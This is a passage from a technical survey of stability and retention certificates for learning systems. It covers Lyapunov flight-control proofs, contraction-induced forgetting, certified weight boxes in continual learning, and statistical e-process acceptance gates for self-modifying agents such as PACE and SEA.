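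NASA's F-15 programme used neural networks to generate correction signals for an aircraft's controller, with a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes an adaptive neural controller subjected to an abrupt change in the aircraft's stability.

Another network in the programme, a "dynamic cell structure" network that learned how the aircraft responds to its controls, also changed its structure. Williams reports flights with it in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*. According to Tech Briefs, such a network inserts new units based on accumulated error. The simple Lyapunov argument does not cover insertions, because a new weight that starts at 0 has its own ideal value w*, so V jumps by w*²/k. A long series of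 insertions could raise V without limit, so a proof would have to cap the number of units or bound the sum of the jumps. Researchers have also derived Lyapunov-based rules for networks that change size, and tested one in simulation on a model of the F-8 aircraft.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes three ways to monitor the F-15 system as it learns. A novelty detector flags patterns unlike the earlier data, and separates passing transients from failures by how long and how strongly they deviate. Lyapunov functions track the performance of networks that learn incrementally. For networks that learn in batches during operation, a "validity index" measures confidence in each output. A Lyapunov function computed in flight describes only the current run, whereas a proof that uses one covers all future runs that satisfy its assumptions. But a monitor can detect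 that an assumption has failed, which a proof cannot.

Moazeni (2026), in *Streaming Contraction Certificates for Nonlinear Networks*, proposes estimating the contraction rate during operation from a sliding window of measurements, then subtracting an allowance for estimation error. The controller may go into service once the result stays above zero. In a simulated network of five nodes, two of them observed, reaching that point took 2.6 seconds and 130 samples, 17 seconds less than a method that first collects a full dataset. The certificate's soundness depends on whether the allowance for error is large enough.

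### A proposed grammar for stable learning

*A Certificate Layer for Multi-Objective Training Across Refinement Scales* (Josephson, 2025) proposes a "proof-carrying stability grammar" for learning under updates. It is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

Josephson collects several nonnegative quantities, such as prediction error and the violation of a safety constraint, in a vector r. She assumes that r′ ≤ Mr, where M is a matrix with nonnegative off-diagonal entries. A certificate consists of positive weights and a rate λ that satisfy a short list of inequalities. The weighted sum of the quantities then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). With two quantities, this is the earlier two-block condition, with m as the weight of the second quantity.

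She then considers a series of ever larger versions of a learner and adds four premises:

- The disturbances not captured by the model have a finite total over all versions.
- All versions share a minimum rate of decay.
- The differences between successive versions, measured in one fixed norm, also have a finite total.
- Each reported metric stays between two fixed multiples of the certified quantity.

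She derives from these that the training runs approach a unique limit as the versions grow, and that the reported metrics decay at the common rate, apart from the disturbances. The derivation is mostly standard, since steps with a finite total length always converge. The theorem assumes its premises, and establishing them for a real network is the difficult part. A checker can confirm the inequalities about M, but it also needs a proof that M bounds the training.

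*A Certificate Layer for Multi-Objective Training Across Refinement Scales* tests its bound only on a linear system with two blocks of 10 to 80 variables each. The bound held, but by the end it was more than 80,000 times the true value. The cross-influences in this system cancel exactly, so it settles for any positive damping, but the certificate requires both damping constants to exceed 1.

The example also violates one of its premises. Josephson says that each of two metrics equals the certified quantity, but that quantity is their sum. When one metric is zero and the other is not, the zero metric is smaller than any positive multiple of the sum, so the required lower bound fails. The conclusions about decay still hold because they use only the upper bound.

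For neural networks, the preprint proposes a protocol but reports no results. The protocol fits M to logged training runs, which would give a measurement rather than a proof. Josephson's claims don't cover generalisation to new data or the noise of ordinary training unless someone bounds them separately. She doesn't draw conclusions about retention either. A user could add the error on old tasks to r, but would then have to prove that this error obeys the inequality, which is the hard part of proving retention.

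### Why contraction erases what the weights have learned

Suppose that at each step a weight w becomes 0.99w + 0.01u, where u is the value that fits the current data. This is a contraction with factor 0.99, so w cannot diverge if u stays within fixed limits. But the same contraction shrinks the old weight's contribution to 0.99ⁿ of its original value after n steps, which is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. If an earlier task had set w to 1 and the value that fits later data is 0, almost nothing of the earlier task is left after 500 steps.

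The same holds for any network whose weights and activity contract together. If two copies, one trained on task A and the other not, receive the same new data from then on, their weights and activity converge by the definition of contraction. Any test of task A must eventually give the same result for both, so no effect of the training on A remains. A certificate of this contraction therefore also proves that the network forgets, at the certified rate or faster. At the rate of 0.54 in the worm example, at least 99.5% of the difference between two copies, measured in the certificate's norm, disappears within ten units of time.

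Kozachkov and colleagues count these "fading memories" as an advantage and note that networks with this property can still do useful computation. The property is desirable in a circuit that must recover from noise. But the theorem applies equally to an old skill and an old disturbance, since both are differences in the starting state.

The network keeps an ability that it continues to learn from later data. Replaying old examples is therefore compatible with contraction, but the lasting memory is then in the stored examples, not in the weights.

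The Lyapunov proof for flight control does not imply forgetting. When the tracking error is zero, the weight stops changing, at whatever value it has reached. However, outside disturbances can make V increase and let the weights drift. Engineers often add a decay term to the learning rule to prevent this drift, but the decay causes forgetting by gradually erasing weights that current errors do not renew.

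### Ways to keep a memory, and what they cost

Slower decay is the simplest remedy for forgetting, but the two-block condition limits it. The condition requires c/d < a/b, and a/b is 2.5 in the example above. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.005, c must fall below 0.0125. The weights can then retain information a hundred times longer, but activity can change them only weakly, so the network also learns slowly.

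A learning rule with several equilibria can hold information indefinitely. Let w′ = w − w³ + u, where w is the weight and u is the input. Without input, the weight settles at 1 or −1, depending on its starting sign. Where w is at least 0.6, differences between trajectories shrink at a rate of at least 0.08, and an input that stays above −0.38 cannot push the weight out of this region. This certifies stability within the region, but a stronger negative input can still flip the weight. Contraction within the region erases everything except the fact that w is there, so the weight permanently stores one bit. Kozachkov and colleagues leave open how to certify stability within a region for recurrent networks in general.

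One can also protect some weights by freezing them and certify the rest. Frozen weights act as constants, so they need no decay, but they can't be used for new learning. Freezing a weight also does not preserve the behaviour that depended on it. For example, the unit that settles at 2(wu + b), with w = 1 and b = 0, correctly outputs 2 for the input 1. If we freeze w and train only b until the unit outputs 12 for the input 2, b becomes 4, and the output for the input 1 changes to 10.

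The remaining option is to require only the activity to contract. The learning rule may then move the weights anywhere within a set for which the activity contracts in one common norm. This does not force old weights to decay, and activity stays bounded if the inputs do. Kozachkov and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights, even strong connections preserve this contraction if excitation and inhibition balance. The proof uses the same cancellation as the feedback rule for subnetworks.

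The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Two copies of the network that start with different activity may learn different weights and never reach the same state. Activity cannot store anything for long, so all lasting memory has to be in the weights. The certificate allows every point in the permitted set, including those where the network fails at old tasks.

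## Proving that earlier behaviour survives an update

To guarantee that a network keeps its earlier behaviour, a developer has to narrow the permitted set of weights until every choice of weights in it passes the old tests. The network then keeps that behaviour after any update that leaves the weights inside the set, whatever data or training method the update uses.

### A safe region of weights

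Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give this idea a general form. Let θ be the network's current weights. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly the network handles an input x whose correct answer is y, for example 0 if its answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of parameter space that contains θ and in which every point θ′ satisfies

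E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here E is the average over the data of the old task, and δ is the highest acceptable error. The inequality holds for every setting of the weights in T, regardless of the dataset or training method that produced them, even if an attacker chose the data. It does not require the updated network to perform well on the new task. The region that contains only θ also satisfies the inequality, but it leaves no room for learning, so the aim is to find a large region.

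The certificates of Uddin and colleagues apply to one edited network and hold for every input in a region. A locally invariant domain covers a region of weights, but its guarantee applies only to each network's average performance on the old data.

Some properties need no such region. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes a type of layer that is provably monotone whenever its weights meet two conditions, so training that maintains those conditions cannot break the guarantee. Retention does need a region, because it depends on which values the weights have learned.

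A classifier with two weights shows how a safe region works. It answers "yes" to the input (x₁, x₂) if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. With weights (1, 1), the points (1, 1) and (2, −1) score 2 and 1, and the old task requires "yes" for both. If each weight changes by at most r, the first score can fall by at most 2r and the second by at most 3r. Both answers therefore stay "yes" if each weight changes by less than 1/3. A change of exactly 1/3 is not always safe, because the weights (2/3, 4/3) give the second point a score of 0, which is no longer positive.

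Suppose training on new data would change the weights to (0, 1). The second point would then score −1, so the classifier would get it wrong. With r = 0.33, each weight must stay between 0.67 and 1.33, so the nearest permitted weights are (0.67, 1). The two points then score 1.67 and 0.34, so the classifier still gets both right. Replacing proposed weights with the nearest permitted ones is called projection.

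### Bounds for every network in a box

In the example, one line of arithmetic covers every pair of weights in a square. In a network with many layers, bound propagation can cover a box of weights in the same way that it covers a region of inputs. The input from the old task is fixed, and each weight has an interval. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between 1.9 and 2.1. The first unit's value then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31. An activation function that never slopes downwards, such as ReLU, maps the ends of one interval to the ends of the next.

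A classifier has one output for each class and picks the class with the largest output. To test an old example, the method compares the lowest possible output for the correct class with the highest possible output for every other class. If the correct class's output is still the largest, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. The share of examples that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the examples tested, and finding it takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

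The bounds are often too wide because the calculation treats intervals as independent even when they depend on the same weight. If two units both copy a value between 0.9 and 1.1 and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow with the depth and width of the network. A wide interval in an early layer loosens the bounds in every later layer, so the certified intervals are likely to be narrow in early layers and wider near the output. In a deep enough network, the early intervals are so narrow that the weights in those layers can barely change.

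A box also excludes changes that are safe only in combination. In the two-weight example, raising w₂ by twice as much as w₁ leaves the second score at exactly 1. A zonotope, a symmetric region with flat and possibly slanted sides, can extend much further in that direction than a box can. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow zonotopes in their framework, but the algorithms they describe in detail use boxes.

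### Finding a useful box

To find a large box T, they maximise

size(T) + λ × (δ − the error bound for T).

The search alternates between two steps. One moves the ends of the intervals so as to increase this quantity. The other raises λ if the error bound is above δ and lowers it, though never below 0, if there is room to spare. In this primal-dual method, λ acts as a price on error. (The update formulas printed in the paper have both signs reversed and, taken literally, would shrink the box.)

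Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, which changes smoothly. A final step computes the guaranteed accuracy of the finished box. Soundness depends only on this step, so a poor search can make the box too small to be useful but cannot make the certificate false.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the boxes that allowed the best learning of a second task appeared early in the search. After that, the search mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search. Training on the new task can then use the box nearest to the proposed weights, or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current data.

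### Staying inside, task after task

With a box, projection only has to move each weight that has left its interval back to the nearer end. Because projection happens after each training step, it works with any training method that changes the weights. A checker can confirm the result by comparing each new weight with its interval or, if the weights are secret, by checking a cryptographic proof that the weight changes stayed within bounds.

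After each task, the developer computes a new box around the new weights and keeps its intersection with the old one. Suppose the two-weight classifier's second task is to answer "yes" to (−1, 1), which requires w₂ to exceed w₁. Training moves the weights to (0.8, 1.2), which is inside the old box and gives the new point a score of 0.4. This score stays positive if neither weight changes by more than 0.19. In the intersection of the two boxes, w₁ runs from 0.67 to 0.99 and w₂ from 1.01 to 1.33. Its sides are 0.32 long instead of 0.66, so adding one point has removed about three quarters of the permitted area. The intersection always contains the current weights, but over many tasks it can shrink towards a single point.

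If the network has a feedback loop, the developer can also intersect the box with a set of weights that all make the loop contract in the same norm. Both sets are convex, so projecting onto their intersection is a standard computation. The bounds on old answers would then have to cover the output the loop settles to.

### From a sample to future inputs

The definition of a locally invariant domain averages over all the inputs that the old task could produce, but a developer has only N examples. Hoeffding's inequality bridges the gap for errors between 0 and 1. To certify an error of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, the error bound on the sample must be at most

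δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. Certifying 90% accuracy therefore requires a guaranteed accuracy of at least 93.9% on the sample. The same correction applies to every network in the box because the interval calculation gives each example a single worst-case error for the whole box.

This reasoning requires the developer to fix the box before drawing the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their printed algorithm trains the network and computes the box from the same dataset. Certifying the finished box on fresh examples would meet the requirement. A developer who then picks the best of ten saved boxes has to allow for ten chances of being misled, which raises the correction to 5.1 points. Sample-compression bounds can also extend the guarantee to future inputs, without setting data aside.

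### Guaranteed and measured accuracy

Certified boxes were first tried in continual learning some years earlier. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, present InterContiNet, which keeps the box for each task inside the box for the one before. Training first moves the centre within the old box. It then takes the largest box around the new centre that still fits, and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy. The worst case over a smaller box cannot be worse than over the larger one, so later training cannot weaken the guarantee. (One theorem in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

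The results on small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) show how far the two accuracies can differ.

| Test of InterContiNet | Chosen fraction | Measured accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, first task | 0.95 | 95.3% after learning it | 90.5% |
| Clothing, first task | 0.05 | above 90% throughout | about 5% |
| Photographs, five tasks of two classes | 0.1 | 72.6% on average at the end | at most 10% |

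Guessing between two classes is right 50% of the time, so the guarantee for the photographs is worthless, although the network did much better than guaranteed. The guarantees also apply only to the training data, and the program estimates them from the last few batches rather than all of it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with InterContiNet on handwritten digits (MNIST), split into five pairs. Over 100 runs, all the continual learning methods did well when the network was given the pair each input came from. Without that information, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. Their method stayed competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, and it also retained the first pair better when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving little room to learn.

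They attribute this to loose bounds, which force InterContiNet to use extreme step sizes, from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ in its own experiments. InterContiNet also looks for any box that meets the threshold, whereas their method looks for a large one. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds with their method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training.

In the photograph experiments, the whole network learned the first task, and after that only its final classifier changed. When each task was to decide whether a picture showed an animal, measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved without a guarantee.

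The language-model experiments trained only a linear layer to recognise hate speech. Its input was a fixed list of numbers that one of five language models, including one from OpenAI, produced for each text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified this layer on the Jigsaw collection of online comments, then adapted it to five other collections. The guaranteed accuracy on the original comments was often substantial, and accuracy on the new texts was sometimes slightly lower than without the box. In some cases it matched or beat a reference result, but that reference used a single language model, M2-BERT, so a better language model may explain the difference.

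The results were similar when a classifier of English reviews learned to recognise sentiment in other languages. The language models themselves never changed in any of these experiments. For a linear layer with fixed inputs, the interval for each output is exact, which avoids the method's main weakness. The experiments therefore do not show that a box could preserve a chatbot's refusals while training changes all its layers.

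### Every dangerous state on a list

A finite-sample correction is unnecessary if the developer can list every case that matters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. It assumes a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then computes a box in which every network prefers a safe action in all of those states.

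The tests used two small grid worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the program has to cross ice without falling into holes. The constrained programs learned a changed version of the task and stayed provably safe in the original. Programs trained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights but does not forbid them, lost their safe behaviour. The guarantee covers only the dangers of the original task, and it assumes that the program always takes its preferred action, so it does not cover random exploration during training.

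### Carrying old proofs through retraining

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) start from proofs about particular inputs instead of a region of weights. Each certificate covers one property, such as that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a chosen one, and lists an interval for every unit. A checker confirms that each layer maps its intervals into those of the next layer, and that the last intervals imply the property.

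Retraining adds a few examples drawn from the inputs the certificates cover, penalises units that leave their intervals, and repairs broken certificates by "clipping". Suppose a unit multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 2 and adds a constant b, and its certificate requires a result between 1 and 4. Then b must lie between 1 and 2. If training has moved b to 3, clipping sets it to 1.5. If the unit's possible results span a wider range than its interval, no value of b works. The procedure then tries to widen the interval while preserving the certified property, and drops the certificate if it cannot.

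The theorem guarantees that every certificate left at the end is valid, but not that any will be left. A locally invariant domain, by contrast, guarantees retention before training starts. In practice, all the certificates survived in networks of up to about 4,600 units. On digits, ordinary retraining broke all 25 certificates, but adding the extra examples alone, without the penalty or clipping, also preserved all 25. Only one of 45 networks needed clipping. In most cases, then, the proofs confirmed that training had already preserved the earlier behaviour.

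Certificates can stay valid even when a network forgets almost everything it learned earlier. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, certified its answers for small variations of 25 images, then taught it the other digits two at a time. All 25 certificates were still valid at the end, but overall accuracy had fallen to 34.2%.

| Digits | Certificates | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
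| 0 and 1 | 25, all valid | 64.4% and 78.1% |
| 2 to 7 | none | 0.0% |
| 8 and 9, learned last | none | 95.2% and 96.9% |

Even among zeros, the network misclassified more than a third. Each certificate covers only images that differ from one chosen image by at most 0.01 per pixel, so 25 certificates guarantee little about zeros in general. Replaying 20% of the old data raised overall accuracy to 89.5%. On photographs, keeping the certificates lowered accuracy. With the same share of old data, the certified method kept all 25 certificates and reached 33.8%, while retraining without enforcing them kept 8 and reached 45.8%.

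### Directions that leave old answers unchanged

Parameter isolation reserves part of a network for each task, or reserves certain directions in parameter space. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, derive conditions under which this prevents forgetting. They make two assumptions: training on each task ends near a minimum of its loss, and the solutions for all the tasks lie close together. The increase in an old task's loss after a change Δ in the weights is then approximately

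½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If nothing has been forgotten so far, the next update causes no forgetting, to this approximation, exactly when ΔᵀHΔ = 0 for the sum of the old tasks' Hessians. For the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², for example, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount costs nothing.

Gradient projection memory, one of the methods they analyse, stores the inputs that each layer received during old tasks. It allows a change ΔW in the layer's weights only if ΔW·x = 0 for each stored input x. The layer's output for x then stays the same, so the next layer receives the same input as before, and so on to the end of the network. The network therefore keeps exactly the same outputs on the stored data without either assumption, provided that the method stores every direction those inputs span and keeps the other constants fixed.

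Exact retention can prevent a network from learning. In the two-weight classifier, any change to the weights alters at least one of the two old scores. A locally invariant domain allows some changes there because it preserves only the signs of the scores.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested the approximation on digits rotated by different angles. With a very small learning rate, the weights moved a distance of 1.23, the loss on old tasks rose by 0.30 on average, and the approximation was off by 0.15. With a larger learning rate, the weights moved 8.19, the loss rose by 2.26, and the approximation was off by 1.55. At the larger rate, a method that relies on the tasks' solutions being close together forgot about as much as ordinary training, while gradient projection memory still forgot little.

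For larger networks, it was practical to protect only a few directions per task. Protecting 20 directions reduced a vision transformer's average loss of accuracy over 20 tasks from 25 to 11 percentage points. To turn the approximation into a certificate, a developer would also need to prove a limit on its error over the whole distance the weights move.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that updates in random directions are unlikely to hit the few directions that matter for safety. It also finds that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction, because training follows the data, and the data can favour those directions. This counts against the more optimistic argument that ordinary fine-tuning is harmless.

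Freezing all the weights of an old subnetwork avoids these approximations. It works if new units cannot influence the old ones and the task of each input is known, so that the network can use the right outputs. Wołczyk and colleagues consider the second requirement unrealistic for many applications.

### How much the network can still learn

A box can exclude every useful update even when one exists that would keep the old answers. Suppose the two-weight classifier, still at (1, 1), next has to answer "yes" to (1, −3), which requires w₁ to be more than three times w₂. The weights (1, 0.2) satisfy this and keep both old answers, but no point in the box from 0.67 to 1.33 satisfies it. A different box, with w₁ at least 0.75 and w₂ between −0.7 and 1.4, also keeps both old answers and contains (1, 0.2). Choosing the better box requires knowing something about the next task.

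Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They certified a network on one pair of digits and then taught it a second, with no indication of which pair an image came from. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first pair, and enlarging the box only for the rest, raised accuracy to 39%. When they used a few examples of the second pair in advance to choose which weights to leave free, it reached 73%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points.

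InterContiNet could still learn new tasks after 20 tasks using photographs, but its guaranteed accuracy was at most 5%. When it had to choose among all ten digits after learning them in pairs, its accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on all the digits together. The best method without guarantees reached 49.4% in this test, so the box accounts for only part of the gap.

A developer who stores old examples can draw a new box around the current weights whenever the old one becomes too tight, so the weights can move outside the original box without losing the guarantee. With up to 15,000 stored examples, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues greatly improved accuracy in the hardest digit test. However, privacy rules may require the developer to delete those examples.

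Stored examples also allow a test that doesn't use a box. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) divides a network into learned features and a linear readout of length at most B. The test reverses the sign of the feature vectors for examples that need a negative answer, then finds ρ, the shortest distance from zero to any weighted average of all the resulting vectors. A readout within the length limit can give every example the right answer with a margin of at least m exactly when Bρ ≥ m.

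For the points (1, 1) and (2, −1), the weighted average nearest the origin is (1.2, 0.6), so ρ is about 1.34, and a margin of 1 needs a readout of length 0.75 or more. The update rule accepts only pairs of features and readout that pass the check, so every certified decision stays the same through any sequence of updates. The features may move far from their starting point, as long as a suitable readout still exists.

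### When the network grows

A locally invariant domain has one interval for each weight of a fixed architecture, so it has none for the weights of a new unit. If a new unit starts with outgoing weights of 0, the network's behaviour does not change at first. But once those weights can change, they use up part of the safety margin they share with the old weights.

Suppose the two-weight classifier gains a unit that computes ReLU(x₁) and adds it to the score with weight v. The unit outputs 1 and 2 at the two old points. If each old weight may change by up to r and v by up to s, the score at the second point can fall to 1 − 3r − 2s. For that score to stay positive, s must be below 0.005 when r is 0.33, but can rise to almost 0.2 when r is reduced to 0.2. The developer therefore has to shrink the old intervals to let v vary more, and certify the box for all three weights together.

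Adding a unit that outputs 0 on the old examples leaves the network's outputs there unchanged. ReLU(x₂ − 1), for example, outputs 0 at both old points, so its outgoing weight can take any value. Suppose a new task requires the answer "no" for (0, 3). Every setting in the old box gives this point a score above 2, so none of them produces that answer. The new unit outputs 2 there, and an outgoing weight of −2 lowers the score from 3 to −1. The certificate must also limit the unit's incoming weights, because further training could otherwise make its output nonzero at the old points. The unit may also have a nonzero output on other inputs from the old task, so the finite-sample check must be repeated for the enlarged network.

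If an update adds outputs to the network, the certificate must bound those too. In one of Pham and Sun's examples, the output for the digit 1 is at least 2.58 and the output for 0 is at most −3.45, which proves that the network answers 1. If the network gains outputs for 2 and 3, the old intervals no longer prove that it answers 1, even if the old outputs haven't changed. The certificate also needs an upper limit below 2.58 on each new output. InterContiNet avoids the problem in its ten-digit test by including all ten outputs from the start.

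Removing a connection sets its weight to 0, so the old certificate covers the change only if 0 lies in that weight's interval. In the two-weight example, 0 lies outside the interval, even though the weights (1, 0) give the right answer for both old points. Certifying the smaller network afresh requires the old examples, and so does certifying a new unit that can affect old answers. Without those examples, a developer can still change weights inside a certified box but has no general way to extend the guarantee to a new structure.

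## Statistical certificates for accepting or rejecting a change

A developer who cannot certify a box of weights for a new structure can still test the finished network on fresh examples, because such a test works for any structure. The test gives a statistical bound, which is weaker than a proof over a region. An acceptance gate uses such a test to decide whether a proposed new version replaces the one in service.

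### Why a higher score is weak evidence

The simplest gate scores the old and new versions on held-out data (examples not used in training) and adopts whichever scores higher. A change that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones equally often has no net benefit, but it passes almost half the time, falling short of half only because of ties. If the two versions differ on 10 problems, such a change scores higher 38% of the time. A harmful change that gets each of those problems wrong with probability 60% still scores higher 17% of the time.

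A stricter test lowers the risk of accepting any one useless change, but the risk of accepting at least one still grows with the number tested. At a 5% significance level, a useless change passes one time in twenty. If 100 useless changes are tested independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Reusing the same problems to choose among versions also inflates the chosen version's score. If a system has a true accuracy of 50%, its score on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Among 100 equally good versions whose scores vary independently, the best typically scores about 70%, so a developer who keeps it sees an improvement of about 20 points even though the true accuracy is still 50%.

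*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports those that reach significance. The usual remedies work poorly for a system that keeps changing. A larger test set reduces the noise, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among the tests requires knowing in advance how many there will be. Testing every change on new problems would work, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

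### Betting on the new version

PACE replaces the comparison of scores with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's wealth. If the change is useless, the expected wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1.

Both versions answer the same problems, one at a time. If both are right or both are wrong, the gate skips the problem. If only one is right, the gate bets half its wealth that it is the new version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the new version is no better than the old one, the gate wins each bet with probability at most ½, so the expected multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.

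The gate accepts the change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one early loss, the new version needs ten wins.

If a change is useless, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). This is because fair or unfavourable bets cannot raise a gambler's average wealth above its starting value of 1. If a gambler who stops on reaching 20 gets there with probability p, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20.

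The argument holds for any number of bets, so the test is anytime-valid, meaning the tester may check the wealth after every problem and stop at any time. An ordinary 5% test is not anytime-valid, because a tester who repeats it after every new problem, without limit, will eventually accept a change that makes no difference.

The size of the bet determines which improvements the gate can detect. With bets of one half, the wealth grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the problems on which the two versions differ. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the wealth has fallen to about 0.03. With bets of one fifth, the same results would bring it to 7.5, and 120 wins and 80 losses would bring it to 56. ZayxShawn suggests a larger test set for detecting small gains, but with bets of one half, more problems would not help detect a change that wins 60% of the time.

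### What PACE achieved on prompt edits

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 language models with frozen weights. Another model proposed edits to the prompt, the instructions that the tested model receives with each problem. The gate reused the same 40 school mathematics problems to judge these edits. ZayxShawn audited its decisions on 120 other problems that the gate did not use, and counted an accepted edit as false if accuracy on those problems did not rise.

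In one set of runs, the prompt initially contained a harmful instruction, so deleting it was a real improvement. In another set, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts.

| Test | Gate | Edits accepted per run | Share that were false | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement, 1.5 billion parameters | Higher score | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
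| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted improvement, 3 billion parameters | Higher score | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No large improvement, 0.5 billion parameters | Higher score | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 points |

The last row is based on a single accepted edit across three runs. The 20-point advantage with the 3-billion-parameter model is within the noise, because the simpler gate's results varied by about 30 points between runs. PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

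An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did about as well as the e-process. It accepted exactly one edit per run when there was a planted improvement, and fewer than one otherwise. The experiments therefore support using some statistical test more strongly than using an e-process in particular. ZayxShawn argues that the e-process works better across different error rates and test sizes, but reports no figures for the fixed-size test in that comparison.

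PACE's caution can make it miss part of an improvement. When the planted improvement was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them. The simpler gate gained all 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each edit, not to the whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If every test used its full 5%, at least one false acceptance among 100 useless edits would be almost certain. Short tests accept useless edits less often than the limit allows. If the versions differ on only 10 problems, a useless edit can pass only by winning the first eight, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Over 100 independent tests, the probability of at least one false acceptance is then 32%. The theorem also does not cover how earlier results on the reused problems influence later proposals, which ZayxShawn treats as an empirical question.

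An overall improvement also does not show that the network has kept its old abilities. An edit that fixes 12 problems of a new kind and breaks 2 old ones ends with a wealth of 1.5¹² × 0.5², or about 32, so it passes. Protecting the old ability requires a separate test on old problems.

### One error budget for an endless series of changes

A gate can limit the error rate of a whole run if the rates allowed for its individual tests add up to the desired total. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives test number k the error rate

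δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)).

These rates sum to δ₀ over an infinite series. Each test is stricter than the one before it, as the figures below show for δ₀ = 5% and bets of one half.

| Test | Permitted error rate | Wealth required | Wins in a row required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 33 | 9 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 3,900 | 21 |
| 100th | 0.0007% | 144,000 | 30 |

Sengupta uses this schedule in SEA, a system in which a language model fixes software bugs and modifies its own working methods. The base model is frozen. The system changes only a "steering adapter" and a "harness" around the model, which consists of the prompt, tools, memory and limits on the number of steps. In the reported runs, the adapter was a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions. Sengupta also designed a procedure for training an adapter's weights but did not run it. SEA's certificates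 record each decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget spent. Because the base model is frozen, they cover changes around it and would not cover free changes to its weights.

To test an edit to the harness, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain. It subtracts an allowance for the edit's effect on the data, then accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. Because the tolerance is negative, an accepted new version may be slightly worse than the old one.

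Another gate addresses retention by retesting the system on n old tasks. It adds a safety margin to the average loss of reward,

√((D + ln(2√t/δ)) / 2n),

where t is the number of the round, δ the permitted error rate and D a measure of how far the adapter has moved from its starting point. Rewards run from 0 to 1. With 50 old tasks, δ = 5% and D = 0, the margin is 0.19 in round 1 and 0.29 in round 10,000. A gate that tolerates a loss of 0.1 would then reject a change that forgets nothing. With 5,000 old tasks, the margin in round 1 falls to 0.019. Because the margin grows over time, a fixed tolerance can eventually stop all learning, as Sengupta points out.

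Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the full system solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 when its algorithms were switched off. With GLM 5.2, the counts were 28 and 24. These runs omitted the gate for harness edits because each of its rounds took about 90 minutes. In a separate run with the gate, it accepted no edits, yet the system solved 36 tasks.

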